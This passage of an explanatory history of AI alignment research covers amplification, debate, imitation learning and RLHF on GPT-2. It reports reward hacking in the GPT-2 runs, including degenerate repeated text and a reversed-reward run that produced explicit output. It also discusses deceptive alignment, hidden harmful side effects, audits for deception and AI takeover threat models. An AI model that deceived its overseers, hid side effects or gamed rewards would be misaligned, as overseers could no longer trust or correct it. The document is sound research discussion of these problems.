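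Amplification thus has one powerful agent and two models that imitate people, while debate has two powerful agents and at most one such model. In amplification the learner has something to copy at every step, whereas a debater finds out only whether it won. Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference is who answers the subquestions. In amplification an independent copy of X answers each one as a separate question, while in debate the answer comes from an agent defending a position on the original question.

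A debate can be much shorter than the corresponding tree of subquestions. Suppose there are 1,000 holiday destinations and the person can only compare two at a time. Amplification can split the list in half repeatedly and compare the winners, which takes ten levels. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough. This works only if Bob can search the whole list. A human-like Questioner might never think to ask about the best destination.

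Christiano made a related point in the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues. An error deep in a tree of subquestions may go unnoticed because amplification never trains on that part of the tree, but a debater who would gain from the error can steer the debate towards it. Christiano said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

Amplification's advantage is that supervised learning keeps the agent closer to what people do. Irving and Christiano were reluctant to rely on this. Christiano expected amplification to need some reinforcement learning in the long run, because a network without the capacity to copy an expert exactly may copy the wrong things. The reinforcement learning version he described is already close to a debate, since the agent proposes two answers and a person picks the better one after asking the agent subquestions.

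Each design can also borrow the other's way of training. Debaters could learn from human-written statements, which Irving and colleagues compare to adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning. This would keep debaters closer to human ways of arguing. It could also ease the random-start problem, because agents that had first copied human arguments would give the judge arguments to choose between. But the debaters would need enough human statements to learn a language from, unless they had already learned one elsewhere.

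Conversely, amplification gains self-play if the Questioner trains to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers instead of copying people's subquestions. Suppose the Answerer says that a tram line will cost 400 million euros. An adversarial Questioner might ask for the line's length and its cost per kilometre, because it has learned that the Answerer's figures are often inconsistent. The Checker then only has to multiply the two figures and compare the result with 400 million.

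Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, developed a version of this idea after a conversation with Irving and Shlegeris. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, an adversary predicts which of two subquestions the model is likely to answer badly, and the procedure further examines only that subquestion. With a perfect adversary, a reviewer could find an error ten levels down by following one path instead of checking about a thousand answers. Hubinger warned that the scheme could fail if either the model or the adversary became much stronger than the other, or if the two cooperated to keep a question from human review.

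Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, from February 2020, combines the two training signals. Each debater is a person working with the model, as in amplification, and the model learns both to imitate what this pair says and to win the debate. If every debate stops after one statement, the procedure reduces to amplification, and longer debates bring it closer to pure debate.

A reader replied that putting a person between the model and the game may change which strategy is best. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the person play each option equally often, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The best advice therefore differs from the best play, so an argument that honesty wins between two agents may not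 carry over to agents who act through people. Hubinger was not very worried, since he mostly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification.

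## Experiments with people in place of models, 2018–2020

In the 2018 experiments on amplification and debate, a hand-written program took the place of H, the human expert, and a small neural network judged the debates about handwritten digits. None of the experiments used ordinary language. They therefore left open whether people could split real questions into parts, or tell an honest debater from a liar. No machine could yet talk well enough to test this, so researchers had people play the machines' part.

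In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued for using people in place of models in debate experiments. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly operates a seemingly working machine, except that nobody would hide the replacement. A debate between two people with a human judge is a social science experiment that needs no machine learning. In its 2019 announcement of the same title, OpenAI warned that some problems might appear only when people discuss a complex question about values, and that existing systems might be "too weak" to reveal them. The company planned to hire social scientists full time.

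### How far off the language ability seemed

The researchers agreed that they lacked good enough language models. In May 2018 Irving and colleagues called unrestricted dialogue models "far from human performance", and in October Christiano and colleagues wrote that modelling H on realistic tasks might take "a high-quality language model". Irving and Askell called machine learning "too primitive" for many interesting tasks and said real debates in natural language were well beyond existing systems. Their paper came out on 19 February 2019, five days after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

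They said much less about when this would change. Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working with Irving at OpenAI, told a London audience in 2018 that the necessary language models did not exist "yet", and that much of the work on judges could be done before they did. In the 2019 paper, she and Irving wrote, again without a date, that it was unclear "when or if" machine learning would reach various levels of capability.

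Christiano was more specific in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview released in October 2018 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said AI was not yet sophisticated enough to hold interesting debates, but the learning problem felt as if it was "just at the limits of our abilities". He said researchers could either study simpler cases while waiting for better AI or push existing systems as far as possible. He thought they might be able to train a powerful AI with debate "relatively soon", and that the hard part would be working out whether they should.

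The 2018 debate paper contained no convincing example of a system that did something interesting by debating. Christiano said that OpenAI was working on one and that anyone looking for it should "maybe come back in six months".

Christiano's longer forecasts were about AI in general. He put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within 20, and said he was very uncertain about both numbers. A machine that could replace all human workers could presumably also hold a debate, so the forecasts imply at least a 15% chance of capable machine debaters by 2028, though such debaters could arrive long before machines replaced everyone.

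### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could debate whether a photo showed a cat or a dog. Two debaters see the photo, but the judge does not. One debater must argue for the wrong animal, because if both could choose, they might both tell the truth out of habit. The debaters talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photo during the game, but can lie about everything else.

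One pixel each is enough because the debaters rely mostly on the threat of revealing it. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he is in effect admitting that she is right. The debaters can therefore establish the colours of many pixels just by talking, and then argue about what those colours mean.

In an example from Irving and Askell, Red says that the animal is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue says that it is a cat and marks a smaller part of the same ear, which looks pointed. Red answers by marking where part of the head would then have to be, a spot that contains only brick. Blue claims that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red marks the area where the edge of the bricks would then have to be, and Blue resigns because the whole area is one colour.

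Each of Blue's lies has to fit the rest of the photo, and each new lie gives Red something else to check. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew how to play, and the honest player usually won. This matches the result of the MNIST game, in which the players could only reveal pixels. But the photo game's result comes from informal play, and they left formal experiments to future work.

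Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version because a judge can win the game with a trick. The judge asks each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the photo as possible. The honest player only has to describe what is there, while the liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly. This is hard for people but might not be for a trained AI system, so the honest player could win for a reason that wouldn't apply to machines.

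The hidden photo also gives the debaters only one of the advantages that an advanced AI system might have. Irving and colleagues describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The debaters have seen something that the judge hasn't, but they reason no better than the judge does, so the game can't test whether a judge could follow arguments from a much more intelligent debater. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

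### Debates between experts

For a more realistic test, researchers at OpenAI held a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, with Christiano among the participants. Two people who knew the subject, one of them lying, argued in front of a layperson.

One debate was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the same, except that the program may make random choices and has to be right only two-thirds of the time. The debaters could point to a short piece of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question.

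The researchers worried that the liar's face or voice would give the answer away, so they kept the layperson's part in the debate to a minimum and then showed the finished transcript to several other people. But even the layperson in the room chose the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding, though it would have been easy to do.

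This was a failure of the format, but it may not show how trained debaters would do. After losing thousands of debates in training, which the human expert had not done, a system might learn to check first that the judge understands the question.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Red, the liar, claimed that a quantum computer needs only about N² steps for N inputs, using Shor's algorithm (which is actually for factoring whole numbers). Blue said that the number of steps probably grows exponentially. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters privately believed Blue's.

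The judge began by asking what the terms meant. After several tangents, the debate settled on one step in Red's supposed algorithm. In quantum mechanics, each possible state has an amplitude, and squaring the size of the amplitude gives the state's probability. Red's step took a small amount from one amplitude and added the same amount to another. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and Blue used this quote to establish that the probabilities must always add up to 1, then pointed out that Red's step breaks this rule.

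For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. If 0.1 moves from the first amplitude to the second, both become 0.7, and the probabilities add up to 0.98. Red replied that a measurement after each step would correct the amplitudes. Blue answered that the contradiction occurs before the measurement, and the debate then reached its length limit of 3,000 words.

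The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the liar. The debate narrowed a question about quantum computing to a rule and some arithmetic, much as the prime-counting debate narrows a large claim to a single number. But letting the judge ask questions brought back some of the clues that the transcripts were meant to remove. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration, not data. Askell said in her talk that people seemed to move towards the truth, but that there was not enough evidence to be sure.

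Irving and Askell list what a good test of debate needs, and the two kinds of experiment have different weaknesses:

| Requirement | Cat or dog | Expert debate |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Yes | Approximately, if experts agree on it |
| The false answer is plausible | Yes, since the judge sees at most two pixels | Only if the expert can lie well |
| The judge can check something | The revealed pixels | A short quotation |
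| Nothing gives the liar away | The judge can easily force the liar to slip | Transcripts help, but only partly |
| There is enough data | Any number of photos | Suitable experts are scarce and expensive |
| The task is realistic | No | More so |

Christiano was uneasy about how far success with a layperson would extend. In the interview he imagined a clever judge who knows no calculus deciding between two physicists arguing about a particle accelerator. He could picture the debate working but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He said that experts can often persuade someone who knows a little less than they do, but that society has a poor record when the gap is very large.

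### Factored cognition at Ought

Ought, a non-profit research organisation with Christiano on its board, did the corresponding work for amplification. In its "factored cognition" project, it studied whether people could solve a complex task by splitting it into pieces that each make sense without the whole context. Christiano called the human version a warm-up for one with machine learning systems. He considered the project the main one gathering evidence on whether people can combine such small contributions into an answer.

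Ought built a web app called Mosaic, in which users split a question into subquestions that other users can split again. Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) reported no serious experiments, only informal ones in which a single person did all the work. Such a person still remembers the original question while answering its parts. For example, someone who began with a transit plan knows whether a rough figure will do for the number of people living within a kilometre of a proposed tram line, but someone asked only for that number doesn't.

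Ought planned to run experiments with about five people within two months. A manager would hand out the subquestions so that each participant saw only one part of the problem, because in amplification each copy of the model X answers its subquestion separately. Comparing this with one person doing the whole breakdown would show how much harder the isolation makes the task.

Larger experiments had to wait for automation. Splitting a question in two, and repeating this for ten levels, produces 1,024 smallest questions, which would take people about 170 hours to answer at ten minutes each. Ought wanted Mosaic to store people's work and reuse it when the same situation came up again, much like the memoizer in Christiano's ALBA program. Reuse would probably help most with short, standardised questions.

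According to Ought's December 2018 *Progress update*, Mosaic still had no automation. Ought had also started a short exploratory project called Relay, with its own simple app. Relay didn't force people to split work into questions and answers, so Ought could see what strategies they came up with by themselves.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which participants worked on a problem one after another, for ten minutes each. A good test problem would take a single person days or weeks, so that nobody could solve it in one turn. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

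This was a natural place to divide the work, but many problems have no such place. If the main difficulty is finding the right approach, each new person may spend most of the ten minutes working out what the others tried. The participant said the experiment had changed how they documented their own projects, so that they could resume them faster.

A relay also differs from amplification in that each person inherits the whole problem and the notes of everyone before them, whereas a copy of X gets one subquestion and returns one answer. A successful relay would show that people can make progress in short turns, but not that they can do so without knowing the overall task. The discussion of the experiment describes it as a way to gauge how difficult this kind of collaboration is, and as too small to settle the larger question.

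A failure would have been hard to interpret too. Ought aimed at very difficult targets, such as having people with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. A success would have been strong evidence for factored cognition. But a small group could fail even if the task could be solved with a tree of thousands of questions, and Ought always expected to need automation for trees of that size. The early human experiments therefore did not settle whether amplification's key assumption was true.

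### What human players can tell us

The human debates were best suited to studying the judge, because they used a human judge, as the final system was supposed to. "The algorithms may change; humans will not", Irving and Askell wrote. They hoped that lessons about which questions people judge well, and which rules make a debate easier to follow, would still apply if researchers later replaced debate with another method.

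Irving and Askell wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice and in teams. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train similar "superjudges". A group of judges might also be good enough if individuals were not.

How much a group of judges improves on a single judge depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But adding judges won't help if they all share a prejudice that a liar can exploit. Christiano said that a judge could make random errors 40% of the time, since these average out, and that the real concern was systematic bias.

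Irving and Askell suggested using job applications to test how debate affects judges' prejudice. In an earlier experiment, researchers had answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, giving applicants names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. If two debaters argued over such a CV, an argument based on the name might look obviously racist, and some judges might set their prejudice aside, but the debate might instead reinforce it.

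Another proposal used gambles, such as a choice between a certain $2 and a bet with a 40% chance of paying $1 and a 60% chance of paying $3. People often show known biases in such choices. But an honest debater can calculate that the bet is worth $2.20 on average. If that settles the question, the liar cannot win, and researchers learn little about debate from the test.

The human debaters were a weaker substitute for machines. People reveal lies through their tone of voice, their eyes or the extra time they need to make something up, and many are reluctant to lie at all. Experts have practised explaining the truth about their field, but few outside law, politics and philosophy have practised making up a consistent false story. All of this favours the honest side, so Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make debate look safe when it wasn't.

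The judge's accuracy would be convincing evidence only if the debaters had practised lying until they were good at it, perhaps by playing each other repeatedly while the experimenters kept the winners. Even then, someone might later discover a better lie, and a new task might require new debaters. Irving and Askell thought comparisons between two formats would carry over to machines more reliably than an absolute result, such as 90% confidence that one format favours the truth. They also thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, though the debate about P and BPP shows that an honest debater can lose for reasons that are easy to fix.

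The 2018 designs had left open how the debaters and the copies of X, which were supposed to start from random weights, would become competent speakers. Experiments with people could not show this either, because the participants already had a language, common sense and years of experience of conversation. The experiments could only help show whether a competent speaker can do the job.

### Learning facts from text and values from people

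Irving and Askell did suggest a source for some of the missing knowledge. People's answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers could add "static data" from books or the internet. The system would learn how the world works from this data, and use people's answers to learn which of the patterns it had found were good.

A system that had already learned from text might need much less data from people. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced system would take millions to tens of millions of short interactions, with thousands to tens of thousands of people answering questions and judging debates. Askell made a similar estimate in her talk by comparing the task with AlphaGo Zero's nearly five million games. A system already trained on medical text would not need people to teach it what a vaccine is, and could use their answers to learn how they weigh a rare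 side effect against a common disease.

Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. Books and websites are full of praise, blame and prejudice, and a system that learns to predict them will learn those patterns too. Irving and Askell wrote only that the text could "ideally" serve as information without moral content, and they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that machine learning models cannot cleanly separate facts from values. They presented the text as a supplement to human answers and did not propose starting the debaters from a pretrained language model.

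## The 2018–2019 dispute over how exactly a machine must imitate a person

To imitate a person well enough for amplification, a model needed more than fluent language. It might discuss tram lines as well as any city planner but still accept risks the planner would refuse, perhaps so rarely that nobody noticed. In 2018 and 2019, safety researchers argued about how closely a model had to imitate a person, and whether even a close imitation would be safe.

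### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his objections to Christiano's scheme in March 2018, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation. A machine that does exactly what a trustworthy person would do is as trustworthy as that person, but a machine that learns to win the person's approval may not be.

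He called this difficulty "X-and-only-X". Developers who want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily test whether it does so, but not whether it also does something else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. Training on the test results rewards solving the cube but doesn't penalize the hidden transmitter. An exact copy of an honest programmer would leave the transmitter out, because the programmer would.

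How quickly an inexact copy loses this protection depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky considered three cases:

- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Most of the protection remains.
- The copy's outputs are numerically close to the person's. A clever adversary could do a lot of harm within that small distance.
- People can't tell the copy from a human. This rules out only the differences that people can detect, so the hidden transmitter could still be there.

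Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought it implausible and was not relying on it. He hoped to solve X-and-only-X in two other ways. A smarter overseer with access to the agent's internal workings would look for hidden side effects, and separate methods would search for situations where the agent might behave very badly. He considered both hard open problems, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced" he was doomed if someone persuaded him that either was impossible.

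Yudkowsky also argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats the Japanese master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. A learner that could copy a person exactly would therefore probably be more capable than the person, and developers would have to trust it before the scheme had produced anything trustworthy. Christiano agreed that exact copying was harder, which was another reason not to depend on it.

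### The cost of checking a copy

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour and discarding those that real people proved wrong. Yudkowsky estimated what this would cost. Suppose the combined system sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can do its damage by corrupting a billion of them. It then has to move only a millionth of its probability from real messages to false ones. After *n* comparisons with real human messages, the odds in favour of an honest predictor over this one are:

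$$\left(\frac{1}{1-10^{-6}}\right)^{n} \approx e^{\,n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. Each requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 19,000 years of human work. Yudkowsky doubled the number of comparisons because a few of the million predictors would survive by luck.

Christiano's best guess was that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. But he had since become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, and preferred to inspect or verify a single model. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and thought that one even ten times slower probably would be too.

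### Good copies in a bad organisation

Even perfect copies might not combine into a safe system. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The whole system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that the operators of a huge machine could likewise all be good people without making the machine good, because none of them can see what it is doing.

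He asked Christiano to consider agents that know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop running at the end of that day. He then asked how a series of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He argued that if none of the agents ever understands calculus, either the system never finds the method or the understanding belongs to a larger process that no agent supervises.

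Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes harmful because something in it searches for harmful results. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't search for such results and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that search. Imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", but their mistakes would make the system less competent rather than hostile.

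He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search without realising it, in which case amplification would fail. He saw this as a disagreement about whether people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to test that on simple tasks. Ought's early experiments were too small to settle the question.

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection only by changing something that made another one worse:

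| Choice | Problem with a high setting | Problem with a low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | The learner must itself be very powerful | The differences may be harmful |
| Time each copy has to work | People can't supply enough examples | The copies may never understand anything new |
| Checks against real people | The checks take too much human time | Dishonest predictors survive |

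Christiano agreed that most of these difficulties were real. He replied that other approaches to alignment faced many of them too, and that nobody claimed to have a finished solution. This is a fair defence of the research, but he didn't provide the combination of settings Yudkowsky had asked for.

### A smaller part of human behaviour

By mid-2018 Christiano's supporters were describing imitation as only one part of the scheme. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls it a common misconception that the scheme just alternates amplification with imitation, as AlphaGo Zero alternates search with distillation. Zhu says imitation mainly gets each new agent "off the ground". He says most of the protection comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system rewards the new agent, questions it about its reasons and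 punishes it severely for deception.

Thorough questioning takes a lot of work, so the overseer audits only a random sample of decisions. If it audits 1% of them and catches 90% of the deceptions it audits, it catches 0.9% of all deceptions, and the penalty must be more than 110 times the gain from a successful deception to deter deception. But if the audits never catch a certain kind of deception, no penalty will deter it. This is the same problem as the hidden transmitter, and Zhu acknowledges that nobody knew how to make an agent explain its thinking reliably.

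Christiano also wanted people to have a smaller role. An agent that has learned from people may meet unfamiliar questions after its release and need new answers from them, but people would respond far too slowly for a fast machine. In an online discussion of the FAQ, Christiano said this problem would probably go away if the system kept splitting questions until only very simple ones were left. A model could then learn in advance how people answer those. It might only have to imitate someone deciding whether a sentence mentions a cost, rather than a planner comparing two transit systems. Christiano thought it more likely than not that researchers could reduce the human part to such small questions or remove it entirely, if amplification worked at all.

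This makes the imitator much easier to build and check, but probably limits what the system can do. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of human intelligence isn't verbal. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks an important ability. An experienced planner may sense that a passenger forecast is too optimistic without being able to break that judgement into simple questions. The system would have to rebuild such skills from small pieces, using much more computation, or do without them.

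The smaller target also does not make the later rounds of distillation any easier, because the agent still has to learn the combined result of thousands of simple answers in one step.

### Krueger and the learned planner

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (January 2019) that even learners that copy people fairly well could be unsafe. He argued that a flexible model that favours simple explanations will learn roughly how people reach their decisions. Because people plan, the model may learn to plan too. It is unlikely to plan exactly as people do, and a model that plans slightly differently could have dangerous aims.

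Suppose the planner in the training data considers the next 20 years and stops once a design is good enough. A model could learn that the planner looks for the design with the most benefits, but not learn the time limit or when to stop. It might then find it useful to acquire money or influence that the real planner would never seek. Safety researchers call it mesa-optimization when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.

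Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He noted that small errors in the copy might be harmless, and that developers might be able to use models that can't represent this kind of planning. But such models also couldn't produce a good imitation of a person who plans.

### Cohen's case for imitating people

Later in 2019, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued the opposite in *Just Imitate Humans?* He proposed putting a group of well-meaning people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and videos, and recording what they typed. A model would learn to predict their keystrokes. Developers could then run many fast copies of it, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system.

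Cohen thought the data would rule out Krueger's planner. A predictor that weighs many explanations of human behaviour might at first consider that the people it predicts are ruthless planners who would take over the world to reach their goals. But they keep behaving in ordinary ways, which is evidence against that explanation. If ordinary behaviour has a 10% chance under the ruthless explanation and is nearly certain under the human one, ten independent observations of it reduce the relative odds of the ruthless explanation by a factor of about ten billion.

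Krueger called this "a very good argument" but doubted that neural networks learn this way. He thought they might improve in sudden jumps, learning to plan in general before learning the limits of human planning. Until it learned those limits, the model would plan without them. That would be most dangerous if developers stopped training and released the model too early, or if it could already affect the world during training.

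A commenter objected that imitation might arrive too late to help. An imitator has to model the irrelevant details of human psychology as well as the useful ones, whereas a dangerous agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its goal. Cohen replied that an AI system trying to take over the world would also need a detailed model of how people think to outwit them. The commenter accepted this for the sake of argument but added that a safe imitator must also copy people's values accurately, while a dangerous agent needs only a rough idea of them.

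Cohen then described a version of the imitator that asks for help. Before each action, it estimates how much it would learn by watching what the people do. If the expected gain is above a threshold ε, the people choose the action, and otherwise the model imitates them. Let *w* be the probability that the model assigns to the correct explanation of their behaviour. Whenever it acts alone, the divergence between the people and the imitator satisfies:

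$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) < \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

If ε is 0.001 and *w* is 0.05, the divergence is below 0.02. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about how quickly the protection fades, but only on the assumption that the correct explanation is among those the model considers. The exact calculation also requires far too much computation for a real system, which would have to approximate it.

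The bound also limits the divergence in only one direction, from person to imitator. An imitator that meets it must give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but can still sometimes do things that people never do. Suppose an imitator takes a harmful action 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the person, who never takes that action. The divergence from person to imitator is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, while the divergence from imitator to person is infinite. If a combined system calls this imitator 100 times, the imitator has about a 63% chance of taking the harmful action at least once.

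*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for a reinforcement learning agent that is penalized for straying from an imitator. An agent that always takes the harmful action in the example diverges from the imitator by only ln(100), or about 4.6, so a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. Its divergence from the real person, which developers cannot measure, is infinite. The paper points out that a Bayesian imitator does not guarantee that this second divergence is small.

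### Six arguments that imitation is dangerous

In November 2025, *AI Magazine* published Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

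Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, two from Yudkowsky and one each from Christiano, Krueger, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and colleagues.

| Argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that decides what to think about seeks control of the world to improve its predictions | Its choices have only ever affected the computation, so it has no reason to model effects outside |
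| Cartesian demon | The imitator suspects that intelligent beings produced its data and predicts the harmful "mistakes" they would insert | A simpler explanation leaves out the beings |
| Simplicity of optimality | It learns perfect planning because that is simpler than human planning | Perfect planning doesn't fit the human data |
| Character destiny | It believes it is in a story about an AI takeover and continues the story | A human author can't write a takeover plan that works |
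| Rational subroutine | To simulate human planning, it must contain a planner, which pursues its own ends | The planner only produces a plan for the simulated person, and nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive alignment | An agent inside it imitates people during training and pursues other goals afterwards | Training gradually removes an agent that does nothing except let the imitation through |

Cohen and Hutter answer Krueger's "simplicity of optimality" argument by saying that the model has to explain all its training data. It would be odd to conclude that people plan with human limitations in most situations but perfectly in a few. If a small change turned a perfect planner into a more accurate model of a person, an advanced learning algorithm would probably make that change. This reply is convincing where the training data show how a person differs from a perfect planner. It is weaker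 for a learner in the middle of training, which was Krueger's concern, and for situations that no person in the data has faced.

The basic argument has a similar gap. A critic in an online discussion noted that we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly had the power to dominate everyone else. Some might use it, and a faithful copy of such a person could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter are right that few people would choose extinction, but a person might take power and do great harm without killing everyone.

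They are least certain about deceptive alignment. Their reply depends partly on how the neural network is built, and they say it is "not a knockdown argument". They also limit their conclusion to systems trained only to imitate. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the leading language models in 2025 were reinforcement learning agents penalized for departing from a predictive model. The case for pure imitators therefore doesn't show that those systems are safe.

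### People who go on learning

A copy could also match a person well at first and fall behind as the person learns. A new planner may know little about tram lines in March and a lot by September, but a trained imitator usually has fixed weights. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, most current AI systems don't keep improving through use, and a language model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one.

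Cohen ran into this problem in 2019, when he suggested that his imitators could learn new skills from textbooks. He withdrew the idea after a commenter pointed out that the people supplying the training data couldn't read everything a much faster imitator had read. The imitator would therefore learn to behave like someone who had forgotten most of what it had read.

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a general objection to pure imitation. He imagined training AlphaZero to play chess at an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and saving copies of it along the way. He was confident that another network, after studying those copies, could not continue the improvement to 3,500 without changing its own weights, and he thought that a person's progress from beginner to expert was the same kind of process. His opponent in the discussion thought that a future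 imitator could do it if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Developers could instead add a separate learning system, but Byrnes argued that they would then lose the safety argument for imitation. For example, a Pac-Man player trained on people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it kept learning from the score.

Byrnes developed the objection in March 2026, in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He predicted that a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra could not learn to solve new problems in it from several textbooks, however many notes it wrote. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, so it has to make sense of the books and its notes afresh for each word it writes. A student's brain changes as she reads, which is why a sentence that was nonsense in the first week makes sense in the fifth.

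A commenter replied that good notes could provide much of the benefit of changing the weights. The model might explain matrices to itself in terms it already understands, then use that explanation to understand the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the notes that help it most. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the textbook, and that some ideas depend on too many earlier ones to grasp in a single pass through the network. He acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. His claim also covers models trained by reinforcement learning, because he thinks that no kind of training can teach a model with fixed weights to go on learning as a person does.

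The objection is a bigger problem for Cohen's plan than for Christiano's. Cohen needed imitators capable enough to stop other people's AI systems, and a frozen copy of a household might not keep up. In amplification, the agent X keeps training on the answers that H and copies of X produce together, so its weights change as the system solves problems. Byrnes accepts that repeated training of this kind would count as real continual learning, but he doubts that language models could use it to learn new concepts without outside help.

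## The same training schemes with pretrained language models, from 2019 on

The 2018 designs needed a learner that could read a question and reply in ordinary language, but they left open how it would learn to do this. Pretraining later provided a way. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and in September a group there published a method for training the model on people's judgements. The group included Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had written the debate paper together.

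### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. The model had to continue passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail, and to summarise news articles and posts from the website Reddit. Training had four steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four versions of each continuation or summary, and a person picked the best.
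2. A copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer learned to score texts in a way that predicted those choices.
3. Another copy wrote two million continuations or summaries and learned by reinforcement learning to get higher scores.
4. For the summaries, people went on judging the model's latest attempts, and the researchers retrained the scoring model 19 more times.

The fourth step has the same purpose as H's continuing work in amplification. The learner's outputs keep changing, so judgements of its early attempts stop being a good guide to its later ones.

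The reward was the score minus a penalty for moving away from GPT-2:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the original text, *y* is the model's output, *r* is the score, ρ is GPT-2 and π is the model in training. β was 0.1 for news articles. If π became 100 times as likely as GPT-2 to write a certain summary, it would lose about 0.46 points, on a scale where the scores of GPT-2's own outputs have a standard deviation of 1. Cohen and colleagues later questioned whether agents that seek reward while staying close to a predictive model are safe.

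Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, since people judged only the style of the continuations. In a trial without the penalty, where a program scored cheerfulness, the model wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". In another run, a programming error reversed the reward while the penalty kept working. The model still wrote natural English, but all of it was sexually explicit, because the researchers had told people to give such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when training had finished.

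In both cases the model had already learned language in pretraining, and the human judgements only changed how it used that language, so few judgements were needed. A network with random weights would also have had to learn English from them. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to GPT-2's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons made little difference.

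Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to its summaries.

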